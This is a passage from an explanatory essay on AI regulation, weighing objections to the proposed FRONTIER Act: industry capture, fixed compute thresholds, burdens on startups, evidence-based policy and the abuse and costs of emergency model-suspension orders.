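Industry can capture binding rules too. Thomas notes that the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. Rules can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the section-by-section summary mentions no power to lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law might not cover those models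 until Congress changed it.

Regulation can also favor large companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it adds 1% to the annual costs of a developer that spends $5 billion on AI and 50% to those of a startup that spends $100 million. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model would face fewer checks.

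Another objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* answers by distinguishing rules that limit what companies may do from rules that make them document and disclose what they are doing. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay the limits, but it is a reason to require documentation and disclosure sooner, because companies hold much of the missing evidence and disclose it selectively. The platform record supports this, since Facebook and Meta had measured the effects of many safety fixes years before legislators learned of the results.

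A power to suspend AI models is riskier, because officials may abuse it. Meta's retreat from moderation in 2025 came after threats from an incoming regulator, and a government could use a suspension power against companies it disliked. To limit this danger, provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the government would have to justify them at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

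Even if officials acted in good faith, a mistaken 45-day order against the model in the earlier example could cost its developer $1.5 billion. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, so an order to prevent damage of that size could cost more than it saved. If the possible damage were $100 billion, an order that prevented it would be worth $1.5 billion as long as the damage had more than a 1.5% chance of happening otherwise. Officials should therefore save emergency orders for dangers well above the bill's minimum, or for those that threaten many lives.
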